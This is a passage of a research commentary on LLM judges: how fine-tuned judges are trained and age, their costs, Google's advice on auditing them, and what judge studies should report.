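Early fine-tuned judges learned mostly from GPT-4. In 2023 Seungone Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus on about 100,000 pieces of GPT-4 feedback based on explicit scoring rubrics, and Lianghui Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on a similar number of GPT-4 judgments. Prometheus 2 followed in 2024. According to Soumik, it was competitive with proprietary models at scoring with a rubric. These projects produced small judges that anyone could run, but a judge trained to imitate GPT-4's verdicts may also learn its biases.

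Human verdicts avoid this problem but cost more. Arnesen and colleagues used them to fine-tune GPT-4-Turbo as a debate judge. That judge is presumably no longer available, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the models they were built on. OpenAI has also restricted self-serve fine-tuning and will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027. After that, most researchers who want to train a judge will have to use an open-weight model.

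Training can sometimes correct a fault that prompting doesn't. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had judges check AI responses against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. One response encouraged a user to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule on regulated advice, but not when it checked the whole document. In almost all such inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient when a rule was part of a larger set, and judges became more inconsistent as the set grew.

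Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably make them more consistent, but further training and clearer rules did. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, though, since a judge that missed the violation both times would also be consistent.

### How trained judges age

A trained judge learns from the answers of existing models but then has to judge answers from newer ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges do this, using answers to difficult mathematics problems from four weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five stronger, mostly newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

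The researchers trained three open-weight models as judges. A teacher model wrote sample judgments, which the researchers sorted into correct and incorrect using the ground truth. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the correct judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make a correct judgment more probable relative to an incorrect one. A third method combined the two.

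The first column of figures shows how far the accuracy of a judge trained on the older models' answers fell when it moved from judging those answers to judging the newer models' answers. The other two columns compare that judge with one trained on the newer models' answers. All figures are in percentage points, and the accuracy measure allows for order effects.

| Judge and method | Drop on newer answers | Newer answers, gain from new training data | Older answers, change from new training data |
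|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, combined | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral 8B, combined | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B, combined | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

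The drop on newer answers averages 3.6 points. Part of it could arise because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. But judges trained on the newer answers did an average of 1.6 points worse on the older ones. If unfamiliarity lowers a judge's score by m points and the greater difficulty of newer answers lowers it by d points, then m + d = 3.6 and m − d = 1.6. On this rough calculation, unfamiliarity accounts for about 2.6 points of the drop and difficulty for about one.

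New training data helped in all nine cases and did little harm on older answers, so replacing an ageing judge seems worthwhile. Singh and colleagues also say that larger judges gain more from new data under DPO, and they report a gain of 7.6 points for the 24B model. Their chart shows a gain of 4.4, almost the same as for Ministral 8B, so they seem to have misread it.

Developers may not need to train a new judge from scratch to evaluate newer answers. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. On newer answers, the Ministral judge then matched a judge trained only on those answers, while the Mistral judge scored 0.7 points lower and the Llama judge 3.3 points lower.

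In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges also did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers should expose judges to the questions they are likely to face. That works for a fixed benchmark, but training on a question this way requires knowing which answers to it are correct, and a supervisor who already knows that has little need for a judge. The score on unseen questions is therefore the relevant one for supervision.

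The "stronger" models here date from September 2024 to March 2025, so a judge trained on their answers may do worse still with the models of late 2026. The judges also did not read debates. A judge trained on one generation of debaters may have similar trouble with the next, but that would need testing.

### The cost of a million verdicts

Soumik estimates that the combined method, which takes two calls per pair, costs about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. A million comparisons would therefore cost about $1,000 with Flash and $15,000 with Claude.

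Flash agreed with the human labels on 71.0% of 400 pairs and Claude on 69.5%. The difference is only six pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (67% to 76% and 65% to 74%). These results give no evidence that the extra $14,000 for Claude buys better judging, though they don't show that Flash is better either. At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, the same money would buy 400 hours of human judging, which a developer could use to measure Flash's errors.

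Llama 3.3 70B also reached 69.5%, and Soumik describes it as having no API cost. Someone still has to pay for the hardware. If a server costs $10 an hour and produces five verdicts a second, a million verdicts take about 56 hours and cost $560. At one verdict every two seconds, they cost $5,600. (These rates are invented, and real ones depend on the hardware and the length of the transcripts.)

In debate, the judge may account for a small part of the cost. Elasky and colleagues put the cost of one puzzle with Claude Opus at $1.55, including all the speeches, so a million such debates would cost about $1.55 million. In that case, using a cheaper judge makes little sense if it is any less accurate.

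### Google's advice on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes advice on checking model judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises developers to have the judge score the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. It also advises them to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, it recommends using more than one judge, either by giving each a single criterion or by having at least two different models assess the same output.

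The advice on human experts is the most valuable, because it is the only part that can reveal a mistake the judges share. Google rightly warns that a lenient judge can seem accurate when most of the test items are valid. Repeated scoring costs little and is worth doing. Google suggests that large swings in the scores point to an ambiguous rubric, but the two answers may also just be very close in quality.

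Google also suggests that agreement between models can help developers notice a deteriorating evaluation without immediate human review. This should work when one judge changes and the other doesn't, for example because an alias now points to a different model version. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out that models can agree because of a shared bias, a memorised shortcut or a preference for the same position. Developers who rely on agreement therefore still need people to check some of the cases on which the judges agree.

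Liao and colleagues found that their judges sometimes overlooked violations when checking many rules at once. Giving each judge one criterion fits that finding, but it also means paying for one verdict per criterion.

### What a study should report

Another Google team found that a judge can reach the wrong verdict because it sees too little. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* describes the team's test of a coding agent with 11 prompts, in which a judge read only the agent's final reply and failed three runs that had met the criteria. An agent might, for example, have checked a command's syntax as required but not mentioned this in its reply. The judge needed the log of the agent's actions, and a reader who didn't know what the judge had seen would have blamed the agent.

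To let others repeat its judging, a study should state:

- the judge's exact name and version, the platform, and the dates of the runs;
- for an open-weight judge, which files the researchers used, the numerical precision, the serving software and the prompt template;
- the complete prompt and everything else the judge could see, including the order of the answers;
- the temperature and reasoning settings, or the fact that the API didn't allow a choice, and how many verdicts the researchers collected per item and how they combined them;
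- how a program extracted the verdict, and how many replies were refusals or unreadable;
- for a fine-tuned judge, the original model, the training method, whose verdicts and which models' answers it learned from, and whether any test questions appeared in training.

Researchers should also publish the transcripts and every individual verdict. Soumik released the stored verdicts, so anyone can still reanalyse Claude Sonnet 4's judgments although Anthropic has retired the model. Some companies' evaluation tools help with record-keeping. The service described in Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* saves each run and keeps numbered versions of the scoring criteria. But companies can withdraw these tools too, and OpenAI scheduled both its Evals dashboard and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. Researchers who have their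 own copies of the transcripts and verdicts can give the same debates to a new judge and compare it with the old one case by case, even after the old one is retired.
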